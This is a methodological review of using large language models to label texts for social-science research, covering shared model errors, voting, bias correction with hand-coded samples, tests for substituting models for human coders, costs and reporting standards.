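HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project, collected answers from 71 models. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where questions usually had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

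They then used a regression to see what pairs with matching errors had in common. These are the main effects, in percentage points:

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Models of similar size also shared more errors. The last row matters most to a researcher who wants independent opinions, because it applies even to models from different developers. Replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones reduces the number of mistakes but raises the proportion of mistakes that the two models share.

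Mistakes in the answer keys may account for some of this. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer and both be marked wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite an audit of ten widely used test sets, which found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. At that rate, wrong labels could account for a third of the apparent errors of a model that misses 10% of questions, and the proportion grows as models improve.

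Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to annotation. The models' departures from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65. Part of that correlation may again arise because all the models were compared with one set of human ratings. An unusually harsh human rating would make every model look too generous on the same résumé.

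Kim and colleagues used one model as a "judge", scoring other models against its answers. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

On a yes-or-no label, two wrong answers always match, so researchers have to look at which texts the models get wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use the Jaccard overlap,

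J = texts both models mislabel / texts at least one of them mislabels

and apply it to the five best model setups on each of three political science tasks. On whether tweets by members of Congress were civil, the overlap between language models averaged 0.52, and on whether articles conveyed a political threat it averaged 0.63. Independent errors would have given 0.13 and 0.12. For two models that are 80% accurate on a yes-or-no task, an overlap of 0.52 means that they disagree on about 13% of texts instead of 32%.

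The overlap between these models and RoBERTa, the small encoder that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had fine-tuned on human labels, was much lower, at 0.24 for the tweets and 0.27 for the articles. All five language-model setups mislabelled 298 of the tweets, about a tenth of the total, and RoBERTa got 182 of those right. One reason may be that RoBERTa was trained on labels by the same coders. An apparent error shared by all five setups could then be a defensible reading of the codebook that these coders happened not to use.

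### When a vote among models helps

Correlation limits what a panel of models can add. Suppose N models are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between one model being right and another being right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of models that are right as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

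Without correlation this shrinks towards zero as N grows. With correlation it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. Dividing N by the second bracket gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.39. Even a hundred models with that correlation would be worth fewer than three votes, and no weighting could bring the nine up to three.

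When models give ratings on a scale and the researcher averages them, *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) splits the expected squared error of the average into three parts:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here k is the number of raters, V is the variance of one rater's errors and γ is the correlation between two raters' errors. Adding raters reduces only the last term of the formula. The formula also holds for people, so a panel of models does better than a panel of people if its total is lower, even if its errors are more correlated.

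Published results on majority voting among models are mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that a majority vote of three models generally agreed better with crowd workers' labels for harmful election posts than individual models did. The improvement was greatest when the three came from different families, and a vote of five did slightly worse.

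These studies tested the vote in different ways. The Colombian study compared it with the best of 15 models, which a researcher can identify only with labelled data. A vote can easily beat a typical model and still lose to the best one. Suppose one model is 90% accurate and two others are 80% accurate. If all their errors are independent, the vote is right 92.8% of the time. If the two weaker models make identical errors, they always decide the vote, so it is right only 80% of the time.

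More elaborate methods give better annotators more weight. The best known, the Dawid–Skene model from 1979, estimates each annotator's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, without any known answers. As *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out, it assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, and language models trained on similar data violate that assumption. Models that make the same errors often agree with one another, so the method can wrongly rate them as the most accurate annotators.

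Voting over reworded prompts has the same weakness as voting over repeated runs. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* found that combining up to ten versions of a prompt made labels much more consistent, though not necessarily more correct.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend looking at the errors before combining models. If the models fail on the same texts, a vote adds little and the researcher can use the best model. If they fail on different texts, a vote may help, and the researcher can check on a hand-labelled sample whether it beats the best model. Different errors don't guarantee an improvement, though. RoBERTa was right about most of the tweets that all five language-model setups got wrong, but in a six-way vote those five would have outvoted it on every one of these tweets.

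### How a more accurate model can give a worse estimate

When labels are used in a statistical comparison, it matters whether their errors are related to the variables being compared. Yang and Wang illustrate this with a simulated drug study of 10,000 patients. An annotator reads each patient's notes and records whether the patient had a bad reaction, and a logistic regression then estimates how much a new antibiotic affects the risk of a reaction. The true effect is 1.0 on the regression's scale.

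They compared three imaginary annotators. The first gets 15% of labels wrong at random. The second misses 25% of the reactions among patients who took the new drug but only 1% among the others. The third misses 3% among patients on the new drug and 30% among the others.

The simulation's formula implies that about 50% of patients on the new drug and 30% of the others have a reaction. The shares that each annotator would record follow from the error rates:

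| Annotator | Accuracy | Reactions recorded, new drug | Reactions recorded, other patients | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 50% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 85.0% | 50% | 36% | 0.62 |
| Misses reactions to the new drug | 93.6% | 37.5% | 29.7% | 0.37 |
| Misses reactions in other patients | 93.8% | 48.5% | 21% | 1.43 |

The careless annotator's random errors pull both groups' shares towards 50%, which makes the effect look smaller. The other two annotators are far more accurate, but their errors change one group's share much more than the other's. One makes the drug look safer than it is, and the other makes it look more dangerous. In this example, both of their estimates of the effect are further from the truth than the careless annotator's.

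Camuffo and colleagues write that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause arbitrary bias if its errors are related to the variables under study. If a study compares the share of texts with a given label in two groups of equal size, mislabelling 5% of all texts can change the gap by at most 10 percentage points. But many real differences in political text are smaller than that, so the errors could hide or reverse them.

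Language models make errors of this kind. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment, adding a party's name to a statement about immigration changed the label, which would distort any comparison between those parties. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, the replication project with 18 models and 37 tasks, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors more broadly. They added random mistakes to the human labels until the F1 score matched a model's. For several models and tasks, the model's labels led to more wrong conclusions than the human labels with random mistakes. One combination of model and prompt scored an F1 of 0.93 on a task about children's essays, but its labels still led to the wrong conclusion on half the hypotheses.

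Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the correct conclusion, they often gave the wrong effect size. When its labels and the human labels both showed a significant difference in the same direction, the two estimates of that difference were within 10% of each other in only 2.7% of cases.

This also makes it easy to choose a convenient result. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was 70%. Five or more prompts for each of those seven models allow at least 35 attempts, so some false positives would occur by chance. But a dishonest researcher could make the same attempts and report only a false positive.

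### Essays and Russian television

Yang and Wang also repeated the analyses of two published studies, using eight open-weight models to label the texts.

The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Trained people scored the children's argumentative writing with a rubric, and the programme's estimated effect on social studies essays was 0.44 using their scores. Using the models' scores, the estimate ranged from 0.19 for Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 for Gemma-3-27B. For science essays, the models' estimates ranged from 0.11 to 0.22. All eight models found a positive and statistically significant effect on the social studies essays, so the main conclusion did not change. However, a school deciding whether the programme was worth its cost might choose differently if the effect were 0.19 rather than 0.35.

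GPT-OSS 120B's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.73 compared with 0.65 for Gemma, but it did not give the closest estimate of the programme's effect. If the models' errors were unrelated to the programme, an effect measured in standard deviations should shrink in proportion to the correlation, to about 0.32 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.29 for Gemma. Gemma's estimate was higher than 0.29 and higher than GPT-OSS 120B's estimate. Some of the models must therefore have made different errors on essays from the two groups of pupils, perhaps because the programme taught vocabulary that raises scores more with some models than with others.

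The second study, by Rozenas and Stukal (2019), examined economic news on Russia's largest state television network. Crowd workers had labelled whether each news item was attributed to Russian officials. By their labels, good news was about 24 percentage points more likely than bad news to be attributed to officials. Labels from GPT-OSS 20B and 120B also showed a significant positive difference. Labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B reversed it, making bad news seem more likely than good news to be attributed to officials.

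Yang and Wang rightly present this as a case of models that look equal on benchmarks but make different errors, but the models also can't all have been accurate on this task. Gemma and GPT-OSS 120B disagreed on 50% of the news items. At least one model is wrong wherever two disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least 50%, and one of them must have mislabelled at least a quarter of the items. The most divided pair of annotators disagreed on 66%. This much disagreement suggests that the models, and perhaps the crowd workers as well, interpreted "attributed to Russian officials" differently. A small hand-coded sample would have revealed the problem before anyone ran a regression. The essay scores are more worrying because nothing about them looked wrong.

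### Correcting the labels with a hand-coded sample

Egami and colleagues introduced design-based supervised learning (DSL) to remove this kind of bias. A model labels every text, and people label a random subset. DSL uses the subset to measure how the model errs in each group, then corrects for those errors across the whole corpus.

Let Ŷ be the model's label for a text and Y the human one, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let S be 1 if a person coded the text and 0 if not, and let π be the probability of choosing a text for hand-coding. DSL replaces each label with

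Ỹ = Ŷ + (S / π) · (Y − Ŷ)

and uses Ỹ in the regression. A text that nobody hand-coded keeps the model's label. So does a hand-coded text on which the model was right. If the model was wrong, the correction is multiplied by 1/π, because that text stands in for all the similar ones that nobody checked.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 speeches from each of two parties as populist or not. It finds 300 populist speeches by party A and 200 by party B. A researcher then codes a random 100 speeches from each party, so π is 0.1. Among party A's 100, the model wrongly called eight speeches populist and missed two. Among party B's, it wrongly called one populist and missed five. The corrected totals are

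party A: 300 + 10 × (2 − 8) = 240

party B: 200 + 10 × (5 − 1) = 240

The model was right about 92% of the speeches the researcher checked, but the whole difference between the parties came from its errors.

| Labels used | Party A | Party B | Gap | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 30% | 20% | 10 points | ±4 |
| 200 hand-coded speeches alone | 24% | 24% | 0 | ±12 |
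| DSL | 24% | 24% | 0 | ±8 |

The estimate in the first row has the narrowest margin of error, but it is wrong. DSL removes the bias and gives a more precise estimate than the hand-coded speeches alone, because it also uses the model's labels for the other 1,800.

The correction works on average however biased the model is, but only if the researcher chose the sample so that every text had a known, nonzero probability of selection. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that coding the most recent or easiest texts breaks the method. The correction also treats the human labels as correct.

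### What the correction costs

DSL isn't always more precise than hand-coding alone. For a simple share, with E as the proportion of texts that the model mislabels and V as the variance of the true label, the variances of the two estimates are roughly

hand-coded sample alone: V / (πN)

DSL: (V + (1/π − 1) · E) / N

DSL has the smaller variance only if E is less than V. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera give the same condition for a regression, where V becomes the variance that the other variables don't explain. For a yes-or-no label, V is p(1 − p), where p is the share of texts that deserve a yes. In the example above, V is 0.18, so the model has to be more than 82% accurate to meet the condition. For a label that fits 5% of texts, V is 0.0475, and the model has to be more than 95% accurate. Below these levels, the researcher would get a more precise answer without the model's labels.

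Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested DSL on three datasets in which every text had a human label. In the congressional tweets dataset, Republicans' tweets were slightly less uncivil than Democrats', according to the human labels. All ten language-model setups gave the opposite sign, and eight of those results were statistically significant. One of the ten setups had mislabelled 48% of the tweets. DSL brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the human benchmark.

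The confidence intervals were another matter. These are their widths when people had coded 10% of the tweets:

| Labels used | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Every tweet hand-coded | 0.08 |
| Hand-coded 10% alone | 0.25 |
| DSL with the worst model setup | 0.46 |
| DSL with the best model setup | 0.30 |
| DSL with three models stacked | about 0.23 |

An interval of 0.30 spans 30 percentage points, which is too wide to detect most differences between parties. Even the best single setup gave a wider interval than the hand-coded tweets alone.

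The last row shows Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's remedy. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the human label from the labels of three open-weight models (Gemma, Llama and Mistral), and use the resulting probability for each text as Ŷ in place of a yes or no. This "stacking" avoids the assumption of independent errors that undermines majority votes and the Dawid–Skene model. The regression uses the human labels to set each model's weight, so two models that repeat each other's errors don't count double. Using a probability also limits the size of an error. When the three models' labels leave the answer uncertain, a value of 0.5 is off by only 0.5, while a wrong yes or no is off by 1.

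Stacking made the interval 23% narrower than the best single setup did, and the researcher didn't have to guess which model was best. The improvement was smaller on the other two datasets. On the tweets, the stacked interval was no better than the one from the hand-coded sample alone, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera acknowledge, so the models' labels added almost nothing to its precision. Their test also fitted the stacking weights on a separate half of the labelled data, which a researcher with a small sample wouldn't have. They suggest using one sample for both steps and predicting each text with weights fitted on the others. That seems reasonable with only three weights to estimate, but the published comparison doesn't show how well it works.

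RoBERTa did best in these tests. Its uncorrected estimates were close to the human benchmark on all three datasets, and matching the precision of DSL with RoBERTa took nearly twice as much hand-coding with an average language model. However, the comparison favours RoBERTa because it had trained on nine tenths of the labelled texts. The results are a fair guide for researchers who already have a large training set, but not much help to those with only 200 labels.

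Baumann and colleagues found much the same in many more tasks. They compared 21 ways of combining human and model labels and counted the wrong conclusions. Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30% or more, because most labels still came from the model. Using 100 human labels alone lowered it to about 10%. DSL also reduced it considerably, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, brought it to the intended 5%. That method has people label the texts that the model is most likely to have got wrong, then corrects for the uneven sampling.

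Both corrections missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the simple mixture did. Using only the human labels gave the best balance between false positives and missed differences. With 1,000 human labels, no correction method had fewer false positives for the same number of missed differences. Choosing texts by the model's confidence instead of at random had little effect.

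The condition on E and V may explain part of this result. Baumann and colleagues split every task with several categories into yes-or-no questions, 250 in all, and many of the categories must have been rare. The models would have needed very high accuracy on the questions about rare categories to improve on a hand-coded sample. A researcher who studies a common category with an accurate model could do considerably better than the paper's averages suggest.

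Yang and colleagues found that DSL needs 600 to 1,000 or more human labels before the reduction in bias is worth the loss of precision. In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's test, 10% of the tweets came to fewer than 300, which is consistent with their wide intervals. The number needed varies by project because the benefit also depends on how common the label is and how often the model is wrong. Researchers can estimate both from the first hundred or so hand-coded texts.

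### When the human labels are in doubt

DSL corrects a model towards whatever the human coders decided. If careful people disagree about a text, the method carries one coder's choice into the results as though it were the truth. Nakamura and colleagues propose giving a range instead. Every unclear text counts first as a no and then as a yes:

lowest share = clear yes texts / all texts

highest share = (clear yes texts + unclear texts) / all texts

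If 200 of 1,000 speeches are clearly populist and another 100 could go either way, the share lies between 20% and 30%.

Reading every text to find the unclear ones would defeat the purpose of using a model. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use disagreement among several models as a first guess at which texts are unclear, because models tend to disagree on texts that also divide people. People then label each text in a random subset as unclear or not, and the DSL formula uses those labels to correct the guess. Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as unclear whenever another reading is defensible, because missing an unclear text makes the range too narrow.

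The method loses a good deal of precision. If 10% of each of two parties' speeches are unclear, the gap between the parties could be up to 10 points larger or smaller than the clear speeches suggest, and collecting more speeches would not narrow that range. On a task like emotive rhetoric, where the three coders agreed no more than they would by chance, the range would probably be too wide to support any conclusion.

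## Choosing a model for an annotation project

Agreement depends so heavily on the task that researchers have to test models on their own texts. A workable order is:

1. Write the codebook and try it on a small random sample.
2. Have at least three people code a larger random sample independently.
3. Shortlist models from different families and of different sizes.
4. Run each model with reasoning off and on.
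5. Compare each model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another.
6. Check the errors by category and by subgroup.
7. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings.
8. Measure agreement again on labelled texts that played no part in the choice.

### The codebook and the human labels

Nakamura and colleagues point out that a project needs a first trial whoever does the labelling, because the trial tests the codebook rather than the coder. They suggest having people code a small sample by hand, then running several models on further texts and reviewing the texts on which the models disagree. The researcher revises the codebook until clearer instructions no longer settle the disagreements. In their tests, explicit rules improved agreement more than prompting techniques such as giving the model a role.

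Timoneda and Vallejo Vera offer a template for these rules. For each category, the researcher writes a definition, a list of signs that a text belongs and a list of signs that it doesn't. If two categories are easy to confuse, the researcher adds a yes-or-no question to decide between them.

Fang and colleagues advise setting a target for agreement, based on what the labels will be used for, before seeing any model's score. Agreement among human annotators shows what target is realistic. In their study-goals example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise had agreed at above 0.85, so it was fair to expect a similar figure from a model. With a target, the researcher also knows when to stop adjusting the prompt.

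A simple random sample may contain too few cases of a rare label. If a label fits 5% of texts, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 cases. Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the sample across categories and stratifying it by any subgroups the study will compare. This approach works with design-based supervised learning as long as the researcher records each text's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. None of the sampled texts should appear as examples in the prompt, because the model would then have seen some of the answers.

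### Comparing the candidates with people

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend shortlisting open-weight models from several developers. In November 2026 they suggested Gemma 4 31B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3.2 24B, with a recent commercial model as a final comparison if money allows. They also fine-tune the small encoder RoBERTa as a benchmark. If RoBERTa already matches the large models, they expect a clearer codebook and better training labels to help more than trying another model.

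Reasoning greatly raised agreement on some tasks and lowered it on others, so the same model with reasoning on and with it off should count as two candidates. The effect still varies in recent models. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets and found that extra reasoning effort helped in some cases, with no consistent trend.

The comparison with people has to use the same yardstick on both sides. Suppose three coders are each right on 90% of yes-or-no texts, with independent errors. Any two of them agree on

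0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of texts. Their majority label is right 97.2% of the time, so a model that is also right on 90% matches the majority on

0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 88%

A fair comparison is between the model's average agreement with individual coders and the coders' average agreement with one another. A careless comparison puts the model six points ahead, even though it is exactly as good as each coder.

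A model can also have an acceptable average score and still fail on one category. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), models scored features of skin lesions from images. They did well on colour but poorly on shape, including asymmetry and irregular borders. A project with several labels should therefore test the model on each label separately.

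Models can also match some groups of people better than others. Omar and colleagues used a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations that recorded the annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models were acceptable substitutes for a typical annotator, but when Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx annotators. With 13 tests, a model could easily fail one by chance, but chance is less likely to explain why all three failed in the same group.

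### How many labelled texts a test needs

If a model matches the reference labels on 88% of 150 texts, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 150) = 5.2 points

so its true agreement could easily be 83% or 93%.

Two models tested on the same texts are a little easier to compare, because only the texts on which exactly one of them is right help to separate them. If D is the share of such texts and g is the gap in accuracy, the 95% interval around the gap excludes zero when the number of texts is at least

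n = 1.96² × (D − g²) / g²

With D at 10% and a gap of 3 points, n is about 420. In that sample, one model would be correct where the other was wrong on about 27 texts, and the reverse would happen on about 15. But this assumes the sample shows a gap of exactly 3 points. If the true gap is 3 points, about half of samples will show a smaller one, and the researcher will miss the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the formula uses 1.96 + 0.84 instead of 1.96, and n rises to about 860.

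Picking the top scorer creates another problem. Suppose a researcher tries five models, with reasoning on and off and with two prompts. That makes 20 setups. Imagine that all 20 would match people on exactly 88% of texts in the long run. On any small sample some will be lucky, and the researcher will pick the luckiest. The best score will exceed the true figure by about

1.87 × √(D / 2n)

where 1.87 is the average of the largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. With 150 texts and D still at 10%, that is 3.4 points. The winner appears to score over 91%, and on new texts it will fall back to about 88%.

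| Labelled texts | Margin on a score of 88% | Smallest gap whose interval excludes zero | Expected overstatement, best of 20 equal setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | ±5.2 points | 5.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 300 | ±3.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 420 | ±3.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 860 | ±2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Most projects can't afford 860 texts with several human labels each. With 150 to 300 texts, a researcher can reliably rule out the models that fall well below human agreement, but can't rank the good ones. The researcher can then reasonably choose among the good ones based on price, privacy and the ability to rerun the study.

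Scoring the chosen setup on fresh texts avoids the overstated score. Fang and colleagues divide the search for a prompt into three stages (explore, select and evaluate) to avoid overfitting, or tuning a prompt to the quirks of the texts used to test it. A project with 700 labelled texts might use 100 to develop the prompt, 300 to choose the setup and 300 to measure the chosen one. If the last 300 come from a random sample, the researcher can also use them to correct the study's estimates. A researcher who changes the prompt after seeing the final score has used the evaluation texts for selection, and needs new ones to evaluate the revised prompt.

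### The alternative annotator test

Even a precise score of 88% doesn't establish whether a model is good enough to replace people. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer. The test requires at least three people who have labelled the same texts. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 texts, and no fewer than 30.

The researcher first sets one person aside, say Anna. For each text, the researcher counts how many of the remaining coders gave the same label as the model and how many gave the same label as Anna. Two shares follow:

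- ρ(model) is the share of texts on which the model matches the others at least as well as Anna does.
- ρ(Anna) is the share on which Anna matches them at least as well as the model does.

Ties count towards both. The model beats Anna if a one-sided paired t-test shows that

ρ(model) > ρ(Anna) − ε

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is than the human coders. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the coders are experts, 0.15 for trained students and other skilled workers, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher repeats the comparison with each person left out in turn and corrects the p-values for the number of tests. The model passes if its winning rate, the share of people it beats, is at least 0.5.

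Suppose that on 100 texts the model and Anna tie on 80, the model does better on 8 and Anna does better on 12. Then ρ(model) is 0.88 and ρ(Anna) is 0.92. With an allowance of 0.15, the t-statistic is

(0.04 − 0.15) / 0.045 = −2.5

and p is about 0.008. If the other two comparisons come out the same way, the model beats all three people even after the correction, although it did slightly worse than each of them. With an allowance of 0.1, p is about 0.09 and the model fails. With the larger allowance but only 50 texts in the same proportions, it also fails.

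The allowance, ε, therefore strongly affects whether a model passes. In Calderon and colleagues' data, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3. A researcher who chooses ε after seeing the results can get almost any answer. The generous allowance also means the test only has to rule out that the model is much worse than a person, so 100 texts can be enough, whereas detecting a 3-point gap between two models takes hundreds.

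The same people must label all the texts, which is often impossible with crowd workers. Omar and colleagues, who include all three authors of the first test, removed this requirement. Their version needs at least three human labels per text, from anyone. It repeatedly draws three labels for each text, swaps one for the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth:

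allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

If people's alpha is 0.70, the mixed group's must be reliably above 0.67.

In simulations with 100 texts, models better than the simulated people passed 88% of the time, and worse ones passed less than 5% of the time. The new test did better in these simulations than the 2025 test and an adapted version of He and colleagues' substitution test. Omar and colleagues designed the simulations themselves, but they also checked the method on images with known correct labels. Eight of the nine setups that were at least as accurate as people passed there, and none of the 36 less accurate setups did.

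### What passing leaves open

A model can pass the test by outdoing poor coders, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report human agreement alongside the result and to use an allowance of 0.1 or less when agreement is low. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test if human alpha is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1.

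Mistakes that the model shares with the people are invisible to either test, since human labels are the only standard.

A model can also pass without being useful when one score is much more common than the others. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts rated whether summaries were consistent with the original article, and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B was the only model that gave it similarly often, and it passed on this aspect. Across the dataset's four aspects, the correlation between its scores and the experts' was only 0.12. Giving mostly top scores was enough to match the experts most of the time, but it wouldn't help a researcher find the bad summaries.

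A model that passes can still bias a regression, because neither test checks whether it errs more often for one party or treatment group. Researchers still need to correct the study's estimates with hand-coded texts. The result applies only to the model version, prompt and kind of text tested.

### Rankings, benchmark scores and size as shortcuts

Haman maintains a free public ranking of models on ContentBench, with each model's agreement and cost under a fixed prompt. It is useful for ruling out models that miss clear sarcasm, but less useful for choosing among the leaders, because their scores are almost the same.

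General benchmarks are a weaker guide. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that a model that ranks near the top may do badly on a specific annotation task. As a rule of thumb, they say models with 20 to 40 billion parameters often give the best balance of quality and cost.

Omar and colleagues' results show how far these shortcuts can mislead. The table gives alpha among three people, then alpha when one of the three labels comes from a model:

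| Texts | People only | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Moral judgements of anecdotes | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Two of every three labels are still human, so the models differ from one another more than the table shows. For restaurant reviews, a researcher might as well use the cheapest model. For moral judgements, the leading commercial models are clearly worth paying for. On persuasion, the two Gemini models did worse than either of the small open-weight models. People agreed almost perfectly about loneliness, yet no model was an adequate replacement for a human annotator. No single ranking of the five models holds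 for all four tasks, but a pilot of 100 texts would probably have revealed the pattern in each.

Across all the datasets, models passed in 35% of pairings with step-by-step prompting, and in 47% when Omar and colleagues counted each model's most successful prompting method. Choosing the method after seeing the results inflates the second figure, as described above.

Published comparisons also lag behind releases. Nakamura and colleagues' paper, updated in October 2026, stops at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in April and February. Omar and colleagues' November paper goes a little further, to GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-5.6 isn't an obvious advance for annotation. Its two versions passed on 8 and 9 of 17 text and image datasets, while Gemma 3-12B, an open-weight model from March 2025, passed on 8, though it had one extra prompting method to try. A researcher who wants to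 use a newer model will often find no published annotation results for it and have to run the pilot.

### Commercial or open-weight

Commercial models agreed with human annotators more than open-weight models did in studies by Calderon and colleagues and by Omar and colleagues, but the difference may reflect size rather than ownership. The open-weight models had at most about 8 billion parameters in the first study and 14 billion in the second. When Nakamura and colleagues included open-weight models of 20 and 27 billion parameters, ownership made little difference to agreement.

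Privacy can determine the choice of model before any testing. Using a commercial model means sending the texts to another company's computers, and the people who gave an interview or wrote a medical complaint may not have consented to that. An open-weight model avoids the transfer if it runs on the researcher's own machine or a university server, but not if it is rented through an online service.

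Open-weight models also make a study easier to rerun, because the researcher can keep the model file. Developers of commercial models can withdraw versions or remove settings. For example, users can no longer set the temperature in some recent models, such as GPT-5, as Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues note in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026).

Hardware for open-weight models can be rented cheaply, although its expense is the usual objection to using them. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera put the cost of renting a suitable graphics processor at $0.50 to $1.50 an hour. At one text per second, labeling 100,000 texts would take about 28 hours and cost $14 to $42. Setting up the model takes more skill than calling a commercial service, which may be a bigger obstacle for a small team than the rental cost.

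For confidential texts, a model that runs locally is the clear choice. For other texts, a researcher can reasonably start with open-weight models of 20 to 40 billion parameters and pay for a commercial model only if it outperforms them by more than chance would explain. A researcher who chooses a commercial model can repeat the main analysis with an open-weight one, so that others can still rerun that analysis after the commercial model becomes unavailable.

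### What labelling costs

Commercial services charge separately for the tokens they receive and the tokens the model writes. The cost of labelling one text is

(C / b + t) × input price + r × output price

where C is the length of the instructions, b is the number of texts per request, t is the length of the text and r is the length of the reply, all but b in tokens. Sending one text at a time means paying for the whole codebook every time.

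Take 100,000 short posts of 60 tokens, a codebook of 1,000 tokens and replies of 10 tokens. At the list prices of April 2026, one label per post costs:

| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | One text per request | 25 texts per request | One text, plus 500 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $111 | $15 | $361 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 / $3.00 | $56 | $8 | $206 |
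| Qwen 3.5 Plus | $0.40 / $2.40 | $45 | $6 | $165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 / $0.40 | $11 | $1.40 | $31 |

The prices come from *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether grouping texts harms the labels. The study gave eight commercial models 3,962 of Gilardi and colleagues' tweets, in groups of 1 to 1,000. Six of the models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy with groups of up to 100, which cut costs by over 80%. The other two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points with groups of 250 or more, and GPT-5-nano's accuracy began to fall with groups of only five.

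Researchers can also ask for several labels at once. With up to ten labels per request, every model except GPT-5-nano stayed within 2.2 points of its single-label accuracy. With 25, most lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points. Padding the prompt to the same length with background text caused no such loss, so the loss came from the number of simultaneous decisions rather than the length of the prompt. Combining the two methods reduces the number of requests needed to assign four labels to each of 100,000 tweets from 400,000 to 4,000. Pipal and colleagues estimate that this cuts the bill for a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50.

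These tests used short English tweets on one subject and ran each condition only once. Grouping saves much less with long documents. If each text has 3,000 tokens and the codebook has 1,000, groups of 25 save only about a quarter of the input cost. Grouping also saves little on reasoning if the model reasons about each text separately.

Texts labeled in the same group may also influence one another's labels. Several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately in larger groups, and Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets helped the models distinguish the categories. The same influence could make labels worse if a file is sorted by party or date, because each group would then contain similar texts. Shuffling the texts first, as Pipal and colleagues did, is an easy precaution. The pilot should use the same group size as the full run.

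At these prices, the model is seldom the main expense. Three people who each label 500 texts, at a minute per text, need 25 hours in total. Fang and colleagues also count the time spent learning the tools and refining prompts, and note that hand-coding can still be cheaper for a small project. On a large project, money saved by grouping texts is probably best spent on more human labels.

### What to report

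The GUIDE-LLM checklist, which Feuerriegel and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026, is the closest thing to a common standard. Sixty-eight experts rated a list of candidate items, 80 voted on the revised version, and an item needed more than two thirds of the votes to stay. Some of the experts also co-wrote the checklist. The final 14 items include the exact model version and date of access, the settings, the full prompts, the handling of personal data, human validation, shared code and competing interests.

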